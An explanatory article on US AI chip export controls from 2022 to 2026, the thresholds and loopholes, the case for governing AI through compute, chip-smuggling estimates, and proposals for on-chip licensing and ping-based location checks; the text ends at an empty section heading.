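# The October 2022 US chip export controls in the debate over AI safety and compute governance

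## What the October 2022 rules did

On October 7, 2022, the United States restricted the sale to China of the most powerful AI chips and of the machines and expertise needed to make them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces US export controls, issued the rules. Officials justified them as a response to China's military modernization. People who work on AI safety took an interest because a government was trying, on a large scale, to limit who can build advanced AI by limiting who can buy the hardware. The US government tightened the rules until early 2025 and has since loosened some of them.

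### Chips, compute and licenses

Training and using a modern AI model takes an enormous number of multiplications and additions. The computing power that does this arithmetic is usually called "compute." An ordinary laptop processor would take far too long to train a leading model, so developers use AI chips, which are data-center processors that carry out thousands of these operations at once. Nvidia's A100 and H100 are the best-known examples. A developer training a large model links thousands of these chips together. Each chip works on part of the problem and has to exchange results with others constantly, so the speed of the links between chips matters as well as the speed of each chip. BIS based its first legal test on those two speeds.

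An export license is the government's permission to send a specific item to a specific buyer. Most goods leave the United States without one. BIS keeps a Commerce Control List of items that may need a license, depending on their destination. It also keeps an Entity List of organizations that officials regard as a security risk, and sellers need a license to send them far more items. Sellers apply to BIS, which reviews applications with other departments.

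In 2022, BIS chose a "presumption of denial" for license applications to export AI chips to China. Officials would start from a refusal instead of weighing each application, as they do under "case-by-case" review. This made the license requirement close to a ban.

### The parts of the rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set out the rules in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), published in the Federal Register. The simplest part added high-end chips, and computers containing them, to the Commerce Control List for China. BIS expected this to lead to about 1,600 more license applications a year.

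BIS also requires a license for a wider range of chips and computer parts, including chips too weak to need one otherwise, if the exporter knows they will go into a supercomputer in China. The rules define a supercomputer as a system with at least 100 petaflops of 64-bit computing power, or 200 petaflops at 32 bits, within 41,600 cubic feet (about 1,180 cubic meters). A petaflop is a million billion calculations per second.

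Chips that China cannot buy it might make, so much of the text concerns factories. BIS listed particular machines, for example ones that lay down films of cobalt or tungsten a few nanometers thick. It also required a license for any item under US export law if the exporter knows that the item will help make advanced chips at a Chinese plant. The press release of the same day, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), gives the lines that mark a plant as advanced:

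- for logic chips, which do the calculating, non-planar transistors at the 16 or 14 nanometer generation or below
- for DRAM, the working memory, a half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less
- for NAND flash, the storage, 128 layers or more

Chinese-owned plants face a presumption of denial. Plants in China that belong to multinationals get case-by-case review.

BIS also requires "US persons" (American citizens, permanent residents and companies) to get a license to ship equipment to these plants, help others ship it, or service it. They need a license even when the equipment is foreign and otherwise outside US export law.

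The foreign direct product rule has the longest reach of the October 2022 controls. Nvidia designs its chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. A chip shipped from Taiwan to Shanghai is never exported from the United States, so an ordinary export control would not cover it. Under the rule, BIS claims authority over an item made abroad if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or comes from a factory whose major equipment is such a product. The seller must also know that the item is going to China. Nearly all advanced chip factories depend on American machines or design software, so few AI chips fall outside the rule.

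The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also required companies based in China that design advanced chips with US software to get a license before sending the designs abroad for manufacture. BIS said it did this because earlier chips of this kind had ended up with the Chinese military. It also expanded the range of foreign-made goods that need a license to be shipped to 28 Chinese organizations already on the Entity List, including seven national supercomputing centers and the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii and iFlytek.

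The equipment controls took effect on October 7, the limits on US persons on October 12, and the chip controls on October 21. Companies later complained that the rules had taken effect too quickly. BIS answered that a six-month delay would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile.

### The chip test, with numbers

BIS used two measurements to define the "AI chips" it wanted to restrict, and a chip needed a license only if it met the thresholds for both.

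One measurement is processing power, which is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by their bit length (the number of binary digits in the numbers being processed). The threshold is 4,800. Bit length is included because chips can usually do about twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so a count of operations alone would depend on which format the maker chose to advertise. In the rule's own example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800. If a chip scores differently in different formats, its highest score counts.

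Chipmakers also advertise a "sparse" speed, which assumes the chip can skip zeros in the data. BIS instead used the "dense" speed, which assumes no skipping.

The other measurement is link speed, the total rate at which the chip exchanges data with other chips, not counting data moving to and from its working memory. The threshold is 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s).

The A100 met both thresholds, so selling it to China required a license. Its dense speed at 8 bits is 624 trillion operations per second, which gives a score of 624 × 8 = 4,992, slightly above the first threshold. Its link speed is 600 GB/s, exactly the second threshold. Nvidia then brought out the A800 for Chinese customers, an A100 with its link speed cut to 400 GB/s. The score was still 4,992, but the link speed was now below the second threshold, so Nvidia could sell the chip in China without a license.

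Each A800 could do as much arithmetic per second as an A100, but many A800s working together were somewhat slower than the same number of A100s. This was a real disadvantage in training a large model, though buyers could still train one.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed the gap in October 2023 with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which took effect that November. The revision dropped link speed from the test and renamed the processing score "total processing performance". A data-center chip that scores 4,800 or more, as the A800 does, now needs a license however slow its links are.

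If BIS had only removed link speed, makers could still have avoided the rule by selling several small chips in place of one big one. The law firm Baker McKenzie identifies this workaround as a target of the revision. BIS addressed it by adding "performance density", the score divided by the chip's area in square millimeters. A chip that scores only 1,600 needs a license if its density is 5.92 or more.

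If someone cut the A100's design into three equal chips, each would score 1,664, far below 4,800. But each would have a third of the area, so the density would stay at about 6.0, and all three would need a license.

A lower tier covers chips with a density below 5.92 that either score from 2,400 up to 4,800 with a density of at least 1.6, or score 1,600 or more with a density of at least 3.2. Exporters can sell these to China if they notify BIS in advance and it does not object within 25 days. Chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as most gaming chips, are exempt if they score below 4,800.

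The table applies both tests to four Nvidia chips, using their published speeds. Nvidia sold the H20 and H200 only after the first test was removed, so their results for that test are hypothetical.

| Chip | Operations × bit length | Link speed | License needed, 2022 test | License needed, 2023 test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A100 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 600 GB/s | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 624 × 8 = 4,992 | 400 GB/s | No | Yes |
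| H20 | 296 × 8 = 2,368 | 900 GB/s | No | No |
| H200 | 1,979 × 8 = 15,832 | 900 GB/s | Yes | Yes |

Nvidia continued to design chips that fit under the limits after the 2023 revision. Its H20, made for China, has a processing score just under the 2,400 threshold and a density of about 2.9, below the 3.2 at which it would have been restricted. Any published threshold encourages companies to design products slightly below it. But the 2023 test deprived Chinese buyers of more raw processing power than the original one did. The A800 was nearly identical to the A100, while the H20 has less than half the A100's processing score.

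The revision also extended the chip license requirement to several dozen other countries, mainly because BIS feared that chips would pass through them to China, though BIS presumes approval for most of those countries. It required a license for sales to companies headquartered in China, wherever their data centers are, because they could otherwise have put servers in a third country and used them from China. In the same document, BIS asked the public for technical ways to limit what a chip can do in large-scale training.

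### The stated purpose

The Bureau of Industry and Security gave two reasons for the controls in its October 2022 press release. It said China was using advanced chips and supercomputers for military purposes, including weapons of mass destruction, faster military decision-making and autonomous systems. It also said China was using them to surveil its own citizens and commit human rights abuses. The rule text is more specific about the military uses, listing nuclear weapons design, hypersonic missiles, electronic warfare and the analysis of battlefield effects.

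Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had given a broader reason three weeks earlier in a speech to a technology summit. He said the United States used to follow a "sliding scale" under which it was enough to stay a couple of generations ahead of competitors. For foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips, he said, the country now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" (*Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, 2022). He also said the technology restrictions imposed on Russia earlier that year had proved that export controls can wear down an adversary as well as keep technology out of its hands.

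These aims are different. A government that only wanted to keep chips from the Chinese military could in principle still sell them to a Chinese hospital or game studio, but one that wants the largest possible lead has to refuse nearly all Chinese buyers, as the US did in the 2022 rule. BIS connected the two aims by arguing that China deliberately merges its civilian and military technology sectors, which makes it hard for a seller to know where a product will end up. That argument has some force, but the breadth of the rule fits Sullivan's speech at least as well as it fits the press release.

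The danger officials described was a rival state using a capable AI system that worked as intended. Their stated reasons did not include AI safety, in the sense of preventing accidents or the loss of human control over AI systems. The rule's design also suggests that safety was not the aim. An American company could buy any number of A100s and train any model without a license or a safety test, and a rule against accidents would have had to cover such training. Researchers outside the agency developed the idea that the controls made compute a tool for governing AI more generally.

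### From 2023 to December 2026

In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required licenses for AI chip sales to most of the world and capped sales to many countries. The Trump administration announced its withdrawal that May, before companies had to comply. It had also halted sales of the H20 to China in April, but let them resume three months later, as Becher reports in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. On December 8, 2025, President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25% of the revenue going to the US government, according to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put this into effect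 on January 15, 2026. It moved chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and memory bandwidth under 6,500 GB/s from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Its conditions include that a US laboratory test samples from every shipment and that sales of a chip to China not exceed half of its US sales. The head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in July that H200 exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August, limited deliveries arrived under China's own import licenses, as James reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). On November 19, a congressional committee published license records showing requests to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and approvals for more than 879,000, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman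 Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). The approved buyers include Alibaba and Tencent, which the Pentagon lists as Chinese military companies. The approvals date from December 2025 to May 2026 and are labeled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026), so the records do not show how many chips China has received.

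## GovAI's case for governing AI through compute

The idea of steering AI through its hardware is older than the October 2022 rules. Tim Hwang, a writer on technology policy, set out some of its implications in 2018. The fullest version, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), argues that compute is the easiest input to AI for a government to regulate and examines what a government could do with it. Its 19 authors include researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organization, and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Five of them worked at OpenAI, one of the companies that such regulation would cover.

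*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* cites the export controls as evidence that compute governance is "already happening", along with government investment in chip factories, subsidized computing for academics and a US order that made developers report very large training runs. The paper takes no position on whether these measures are wise or effective, and its authors disagree about which further policies would be desirable.

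### Why compute is easier to control than data or ideas

The case for governing compute depends on its importance to what AI systems can do. Sastry and colleagues point out that the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010, a 350-million-fold increase over 13 years. Performance per dollar doubled only every two years or more, so most of the growth came from developers buying more chips. They bought more because of "scaling laws", which describe how a model's error on its training task falls predictably as developers add compute, data and model size. The laws are less reliable for predicting when a model will acquire a particular skill.

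The case for regulating compute then depends on four properties, and the 2022 rules use all of them.

Large AI data centers are detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling, and the buildings can cover several football fields. BIS relied on this when it required a license for chips that the exporter knows are going into a Chinese supercomputer, since exporters are more likely to know about machines that are hard to hide. But someone could put a data center underground or inside another industrial site, and satellite photographs do not show what the computers inside are doing.

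Chips are also excludable, meaning that whoever holds one can stop others from using it. By contrast, anyone can copy a published algorithm for almost nothing, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Refusing to sell a chip keeps the buyer from having that chip but not from renting one, and the 2022 rules left Chinese companies largely free to rent chips in other countries.

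BIS could write a numerical test for chips because compute is quantifiable. Nobody could write a similar test for talent. Citation counts, for example, vary by field and favor older researchers.

Finally, the supply chain for the chips is very concentrated. Nvidia had more than 90% of the market for data-center GPUs, the chips used for most AI training. TSMC had about 90% of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips in 2020, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that TSMC needs. This concentration gives the foreign direct product rule its long reach, and it is also the property that China has most reason to change.

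Sastry and colleagues rate compute "high" on all four properties, and they don't rate data, algorithms or talent "high" on any of them. These ratings are their own judgments, but the contrast between physical chips and digital files is hard to dispute.

Most regulation applies once a product exists and restricts its harmful uses. GovAI's researchers think this is inadequate for the most dangerous models. A copy of a model runs on little hardware, so regulators would struggle to find every copy, especially after a theft. A model could also do serious harm while its developer is still using it only internally. Training is easier to monitor because a developer has to gather thousands of chips in a few places.

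### Visibility, allocation and enforcement

Sastry and colleagues group possible policies by what they would help a government do. One such goal is visibility, or knowing who is building advanced AI. Officials can learn something from public information about data centers, and more by requiring reports. President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no publicly known model had reached by February 2024. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

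Allocation means changing who gets compute. A government could subsidize chips for medical research or cyberdefense, or join other countries in a shared laboratory modeled on CERN, the European physics center. It could also slow the whole field through a "compute reserve" that would buy most leading chips at market prices and release them at a chosen rate, somewhat as a central bank manages the money supply. The paper that proposes the reserve also notes that societies rarely trust officials with that much control over a technical field.

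Enforcement means stopping or punishing violations. Regulators could have chipmakers limit how many chips can link together at full speed, or give several parties a veto over risky training runs. They could also have cloud companies cut off customers who skip a required audit. The paper calls the hardware-based versions "highly speculative".

The export controls mainly govern the allocation of compute, through what Sastry and colleagues call "negative redistribution", which means making it harder for particular countries to get compute. They describe allocation in general as "a blunt tool", since officials have to guess in advance which users will do harm. Governments cannot reliably see what a chip is doing after the sale, so BIS restricts sales based on the buyer's identity and location. The rules therefore block chips for a Chinese climate model as well as for a weapons simulation. They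 may also give Chinese researchers the impression that the United States is targeting them as people.

### The chip registry

Governments could use an international AI chip registry to track who holds the chips. The manufacturer would put a unique identifier on each chip, and chipmakers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer to a ledger. Auditors could then check whether the last reported holder still had the chips, and would know whom to ask about any that were missing.

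Sastry and colleagues do not settle how to add the identifier cheaply without damaging the chip. One candidate is a "physically unclonable function", a circuit that identifies a chip by its tiny manufacturing variations. They worry less about unregistered "ghost chips", because almost nobody could secretly build a factory able to make advanced chips.

A registry of chip owners would not record who rents a chip or what the chip computes, so cloud companies would also have to identify and report their large customers. The paper also considers how a corrupt or oppressive government might misuse the records. It suggests limiting the registry to certain chips or large quantities, and settling the privacy questions before it is built.

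### Who would be regulated

To show that compute rules need not reach ordinary people, Sastry and colleagues put a price on the 2023 reporting threshold. They say that buying enough cloud compute to train a 10^26-operation model would cost at least $100 million. A footnote gives their assumptions. An H100 performs at most 990 trillion operations per second, developers achieve about 30% of that in practice, and an hour costs $5.60. One hour on one chip therefore provides:

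990 × 10^12 × 0.30 × 3,600 ≈ 1.07 × 10^18 operations

| Training run | H100-hours | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 × 10^25 operations (an estimate for GPT-4) | 18.7 million | $105 million |
| 10^26 operations (the 2023 threshold) | 93.5 million | $524 million |

The $100 million figure is based on a training run the size of GPT-4's, which is a fifth of the 10^26-operation threshold. "At least $100 million" is still true of a run at the threshold, but the cost would be about five times higher, which strengthens the paper's case. Reaching 10^26 operations in three months would take about 43,000 H100s, far beyond the means of a university laboratory or an ordinary start-up. According to the paper's estimate, AI data-center chips were only about one in 400,000 of all chips made in 2022.

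The United States now applies a much lower threshold to Chinese customers, meant to deny compute to a rival rather than to catch the largest training runs. Under a November 2026 rule, a company supplying US chips to a data center abroad needs a license if the center provides Chinese firms with more computing power than about 750 H100s, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). On the assumptions above, 750 H100s would take about 14 years to perform 10^26 operations.

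### Objections and guardrails

Any fixed compute threshold becomes less effective over time, because researchers find ways to get the same performance from fewer operations and chips do more per dollar. Developers may also learn to spread training across many small data centers, which would be harder to detect. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable models will still need the most compute as long as scaling keeps improving performance, so regulators could keep track of the leading developers. They accept that older capabilities will spread anyway. On this view, compute governance delays access to a capability, and society has to use that time to prepare defenses.

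Some dangerous models may need little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10^23 operations to train, and a successor might help someone design a pathogen. Published models are a related problem. Because Meta had released the weights of Llama 2 Chat (the numbers that make up the trained model), researchers were able to remove its safety training with $200 and one GPU. The authors compare compute to uranium but concede that the comparison fails here, because people who download a model's weights don't need the compute that trained it, whereas building a bomb from a design still takes uranium.

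Buyers can also evade controls by smuggling chips, using weaker ones or renting computing power. The decoupling objection is that, over a longer period, they can fund a supply chain without American technology, which would leave the United States with less influence over compute of any kind. Defenders of the controls answer that China was pursuing this independence long before 2022.

The remaining objections are about the regulator. Its records of who uses compute and for what could expose private information and trade secrets, and would attract spies. An agency that can withhold compute would also control an increasingly important resource. Companies could try to capture the agency, and governments could use its power against dissidents.

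Sastry and colleagues propose five guardrails:

- exclude small-scale AI computing and chips that are not for AI
- use methods that protect privacy, ideally revealing only whether a computation followed the rules
- reserve compute controls for harms too large for anyone to compensate afterwards
- review thresholds and lists of controlled items at least once a year
- include legal safeguards such as public comment, judicial review and limits on what regulators may demand

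The US export controls follow some of these recommendations more closely than others. BIS exempted most gaming chips and has revised its thresholds. But it refused nearly all Chinese buyers regardless of purpose, and it put the 2022 chip controls into force two weeks after announcing them.

### Have the controls held back Chinese AI?

Losing access to the best chips seems to have done little damage to Chinese developers' results on public tests, though it should have hurt them if compute matters as much as Sastry and colleagues think. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States had far more compute. A year later, V4, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, beat OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on competitive coding tests, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. DeepSeek acknowledged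 that V4 still trailed the best closed models in general knowledge.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, sees a larger gap. He told potential investors in May 2026 that China was six to 18 months behind the US and blamed a lack of computing power, not talent, according to a transcript leaked in July (Li 2026, *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI*). DeepSeek did not confirm the transcript (Feng 2026, *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s surprising philosophy revealed in leak*), but an investor in the company vouched for it (李 and 温 2026, *7300字干货版丨梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？*).

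His details come from excerpts in 凤凰网科技's *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (2026). He said DeepSeek had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, most of which had arrived in the previous month or two. The largest American models, he said, activate about 800 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) at a time, and Chinese ones only tens of billions. Training a model as large as the American ones would take 50,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. 李 and 温 report that he told the investors DeepSeek sizes its models to what its chips can train, and that it has never had enough chips to find out where scaling stops working.

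Liang's estimates are loose. At one point in the same meeting he said "two years", and American companies generally do not publish the size of their models. He is also raising money to buy chips, which gives him a reason to say he lacks them. Still, his account explains how Chinese models can be good while compute remains important. DeepSeek gets more out of each chip than its rivals, and with more chips it would train a bigger model. Tang Jie, chief scientist of the Chinese developer Zhipu (Z.AI), thinks the gap "may in fact be widening" because American companies keep many models unreleased, according to eWeek's *China’s AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*. If he is right, public tests understate the American lead.

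A shortage of computing power can also limit how many people use a model. In November 2026, DeepSeek's free users complained of tighter daily limits and notices about busy servers, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Sets New Limits for Free Users Due to Insufficient Computing Power* (2026). Rising demand could produce the same notices without export controls.

The clearest sign that access to American chips matters comes from companies that rented them. The Information, cited by KIberblick, reported that Nvidia chips outside China were decisive in developing Kimi K3, a leading model from the Chinese company Moonshot. K3 is therefore poor evidence that Chinese developers can do without American hardware. The November rule restricts these rentals. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that Moonshot expects the interval between major models to grow from six months to a year or more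 if it loses overseas compute entirely (*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, The Business Times, 2026). Computing power inside China could not replace it, according to *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026). These are forecasts by unnamed insiders, made a week after the rule took effect.

The Business Times reports that Z.AI missed its November release date for GLM-5.5 partly because American companies have become better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. Anthropic said in September that it had seen nearly 200 million suspicious exchanges with its Claude models, and it named Alibaba, Moonshot and Zhipu, according to 陳. Moonshot had denied in July that K3's performance came from distillation. Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for, and a limit on chip sales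 doesn't prevent it.

Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee, attributed the Chinese shortage to export controls, weaker and scarcer domestic chips, and much less capital. Liang said that even 50 billion (presumably yuan) would not be enough for DeepSeek to train the largest models, according to 李 and 温. Beijing has also kept chips out. In April 2026 the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said Nvidia had not sold any H200s to China because the Chinese government had not let companies buy them, as Eye on China reports. Part of the gap also comes from American construction, which CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* treats as the other half of the US strategy. The controls have probably made Chinese models smaller and delayed them, but this evidence does not show by how many months.

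There are signs of the decoupling that critics predicted, but it is far from complete. According to 凤凰网科技, Liang said that four of Huawei's new chips could replace one of Nvidia's, though two years late, and that within a year nobody would doubt the software for Chinese chips. He thought the bottleneck was production. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* finds that US limits on chipmaking equipment make large-scale production more expensive for China, and that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek still rely mainly on Nvidia. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that three million H200s exported in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce itself until at least 2028. The piece argues for keeping the controls, but its estimate is consistent with Liang's view that production is the bottleneck.

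Even a real delay may do little for safety if Chinese developers publish the models they eventually train. Liang said DeepSeek would probably release the weights of even its strongest models. Anyone with enough chips to run such a model can then use it or strip out its safety training, both of which take far fewer chips than training the model.

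## Proposals to track chips and build rules into them

BIS reviews a sale before the chip ships but has few ways to find out where the chip goes afterwards. Smugglers have moved large numbers of restricted chips into China. Some researchers and lawmakers want exporters to check where their chips are. A more ambitious proposal is to design chips that stop working for an unauthorized owner.

### How chips reach China

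Nvidia often sells its chips through other companies rather than directly to the user. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller on its way to a data center, and any of them can send it somewhere else. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), described this chain in an interview with Tavenner, *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026). He added that most of the manufacturing happens outside the United States, so American officers rarely get a chance to stop a shipment. BIS relies on trade data, intelligence, tips, companies' own disclosures and visits to foreign buyers. Its resources for this work are "extremely constrained", according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*.

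Chinese developers have good reasons to want the chips. Of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two were trained on Chinese chips, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Reselling smuggled chips is also legal inside China.

The largest case so far involves Supermicro, an American server maker. US prosecutors accuse several of its employees of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia servers to a front company that sent most of them on to China. The indictment explicitly places only $510 million worth in China, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). In another case, Bloomberg reported that the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but that Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at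 Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has proved that the other 50,000 or so went to China, and Epoch AI allows that none may have.

Trade records also suggest that restricted chips are reaching China. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace restricted chips to Chinese universities and through neighboring countries. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Two countries' trade statistics can differ for innocent reasons, but a gap this large is hard to explain that way.

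US authorities have secretly put tracking devices in some shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can expose a smuggler only if investigators already suspect the shipment.

### How many chips

Tavenner cites an estimate, without naming its source, that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The best match is Epoch AI's median estimate of 466,000 chips. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about Chinese technology and policy, estimated 452,000, but in H100-equivalents, a unit that counts a faster chip as more than one H100. ChinaTalk's median for actual chips was 378,000.

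| Estimate | Period | Chips (median and 90% range) | H100-equivalents (median and 90% range) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CNAS | 2024 | 136,000 (17,000–772,000) | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–25 | 378,000 (191,000–1,012,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 2024–25 | 466,000 (211,000–1,086,000) | 663,000 (294,000–1,593,000) |

Epoch AI made two estimates and combined them. For the first, it added up public allegations of diversion, which totaled almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have arrived, then increased it to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000.

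For the second, Epoch AI multiplied the number of vendors selling smuggled chips in China by the likely sales of each. It then raised the result somewhat to account for buyers who arrange their own imports, which gave a median of about 700,000. The method follows an earlier model by CNAS (2025), which put the number smuggled in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand.

The weakest input is the share of smuggling that investigators and journalists detect. Epoch AI uses a median of 25% and a range of 10% to 80%, based partly on evidence about tax evasion and corporate fraud. For the same known cases, a 10% detection rate implies eight times as much smuggling as an 80% rate. Some chips are probably counted in both estimates, so their agreement is weaker support than it looks.

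Even so, the low end of Epoch AI's range is 211,000 chips, and its median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In an October 2023 CNAS report, Tim Fist and Erich Grunewald judged that smuggling was still fairly small but expected it to grow.

### Building rules into the chip

In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), CNAS set out a design for what it calls on-chip governance. CNAS took BIS's October 2023 request for technical ways to limit large-scale training as a sign of official interest in the idea.

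The main component is a security module on every high-end data-center chip. The module checks that the chip's software, including the firmware that runs the hardware at a low level, is genuine and up to date. It can also check for an operating license, a digital key that the manufacturer or a regulator must renew periodically. If a check fails, the module blocks the chip from operating.

Suppose a company in Malaysia buys 1,000 chips whose licenses last 90 days, and inspectors later find that 200 are missing. The manufacturer stops renewing those 200 licenses, and the missing chips stop working within 90 days, wherever they are. With 10-day licenses they would stop sooner, but a fault in the renewal system would also shut down honest customers' chips sooner.

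The module would also make remote attestation possible, meaning that the chip could produce a cryptographic proof of what hardware and software is running, which someone elsewhere could check. CNAS suggests that a developer could use this to prove how much computation a training run took, or which dataset went into it, without revealing the data. This is the part of the design most relevant to AI safety, because a regulator could use it to check whether developers were reporting their largest training runs. CNAS also hopes it would help countries verify international agreements.

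Much of the technology already exists. Apple uses similar features to keep unauthorized apps off iPhones, and Google uses them to check remotely that nobody has compromised the chips in its data centers. But CNAS acknowledges that manufacturers don't usually design these features to withstand a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the chip, as a smuggler's customer would. A month later, Sastry and colleagues called hardware-based enforcement "highly speculative". This is compatible with CNAS's assessment, because nobody has shown that the existing components would resist a determined government.

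CNAS therefore proposed introducing the features in stages:

1. Chipmakers use a firmware update to add an early version of the operating license to chips going to countries where diversion is likely.
2. They make chips tamper-evident, so that any attempt to alter one leaves a permanent mark for an inspector to find.
3. They make later generations tamper-proof, which reduces the need for inspections.

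CNAS estimated that leading companies could achieve adequate security in 18 months to four years. Governments would also need a record of who owns each chip, similar to the registry that Sastry and colleagues propose.

Supporters argue that these measures would let BIS write narrower export controls. Its broad refusals cost American companies sales and encourage foreign customers to look for suppliers elsewhere. If someone could switch off a diverted chip, BIS could approve sales to riskier buyers. CNAS suggested that the Commerce Department ease exports, including those to lower-risk customers in China, for chipmakers that add specific security features.

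When BIS eased its policy on the H200 in January 2026, it set other conditions. Chipmakers have less reason to build expensive security features if they can get better access to China without them.

### Checking location with pings

Ping-based location verification is a more modest idea. A trusted server sends a message to a chip, the chip returns a reply signed with its own cryptographic key, and the server measures how long the exchange took. Signals travel through optical fiber at about 200,000 kilometers per second, or 200 kilometers per millisecond. This gives an upper limit on the distance:

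maximum distance in km = 200 × (round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2)

Shenzhen is some 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, so a signal from a Singapore server to a chip in Shenzhen and back takes at least about 26 milliseconds. If a reply arrives after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometers of Singapore and is not in mainland China. If it takes 40 milliseconds, the chip could be as far as 4,000 kilometers away. It might be in Malaysia on a slow connection or in Shanghai, and someone would have to investigate.

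Cables don't run straight and network equipment adds delay, so the chip is usually much closer than the maximum distance calculated from the reply time. Added delay can only make a chip look farther away, so a smuggler gains nothing by slowing the reply, but an honest owner with a poor connection may fail the test.

Verifying a chip's location is harder near China's borders. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), includes a case study of telling Japan from China. CSET puts the accuracy of location checks at about 20 miles (32 kilometers) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That distance adds about a third of a millisecond to a signal's round trip, so the trusted servers have to be close to the chips and have good connections to them. The method also depends on the chip's key staying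 secret, so it needs some of the hardware security that CNAS wanted.

### How pings compare with inspections

Feldgoise and his CSET colleagues Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in *Tracking AI Chips* (2026). Feldgoise told Tavenner that they reviewed five kinds of method: physical inspections, mail-in inspections, video inspections, inventory management tools and geolocation. Geolocation includes GPS, pings and estimates based on the networks a chip connects to.

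They judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and pings met all four criteria. The others were not secure enough, and some also fell short on accuracy or verifiability.

The researchers then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare costs. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than pings. The ranking is therefore fairly robust to the assumptions they varied, but the simulations don't show how much smuggling pings would prevent. Feldgoise said pings would give BIS leads and force smugglers to spend money evading them, and that the deterrent effect is "unknowable". He also said pings have "serious limitations", and he would keep inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

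Even a perfect location check would not show who uses a chip or what they use it for. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* treats these questions as separate from where the chip is. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a GPU in Singapore, which could be serving an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Moonshot's rented chips outside China would presumably have passed a ping test, because they were in the country where their owner said they were. BIS's November 2026 rule on rentals addresses a problem that location checks cannot solve.

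### The Chip Security Act

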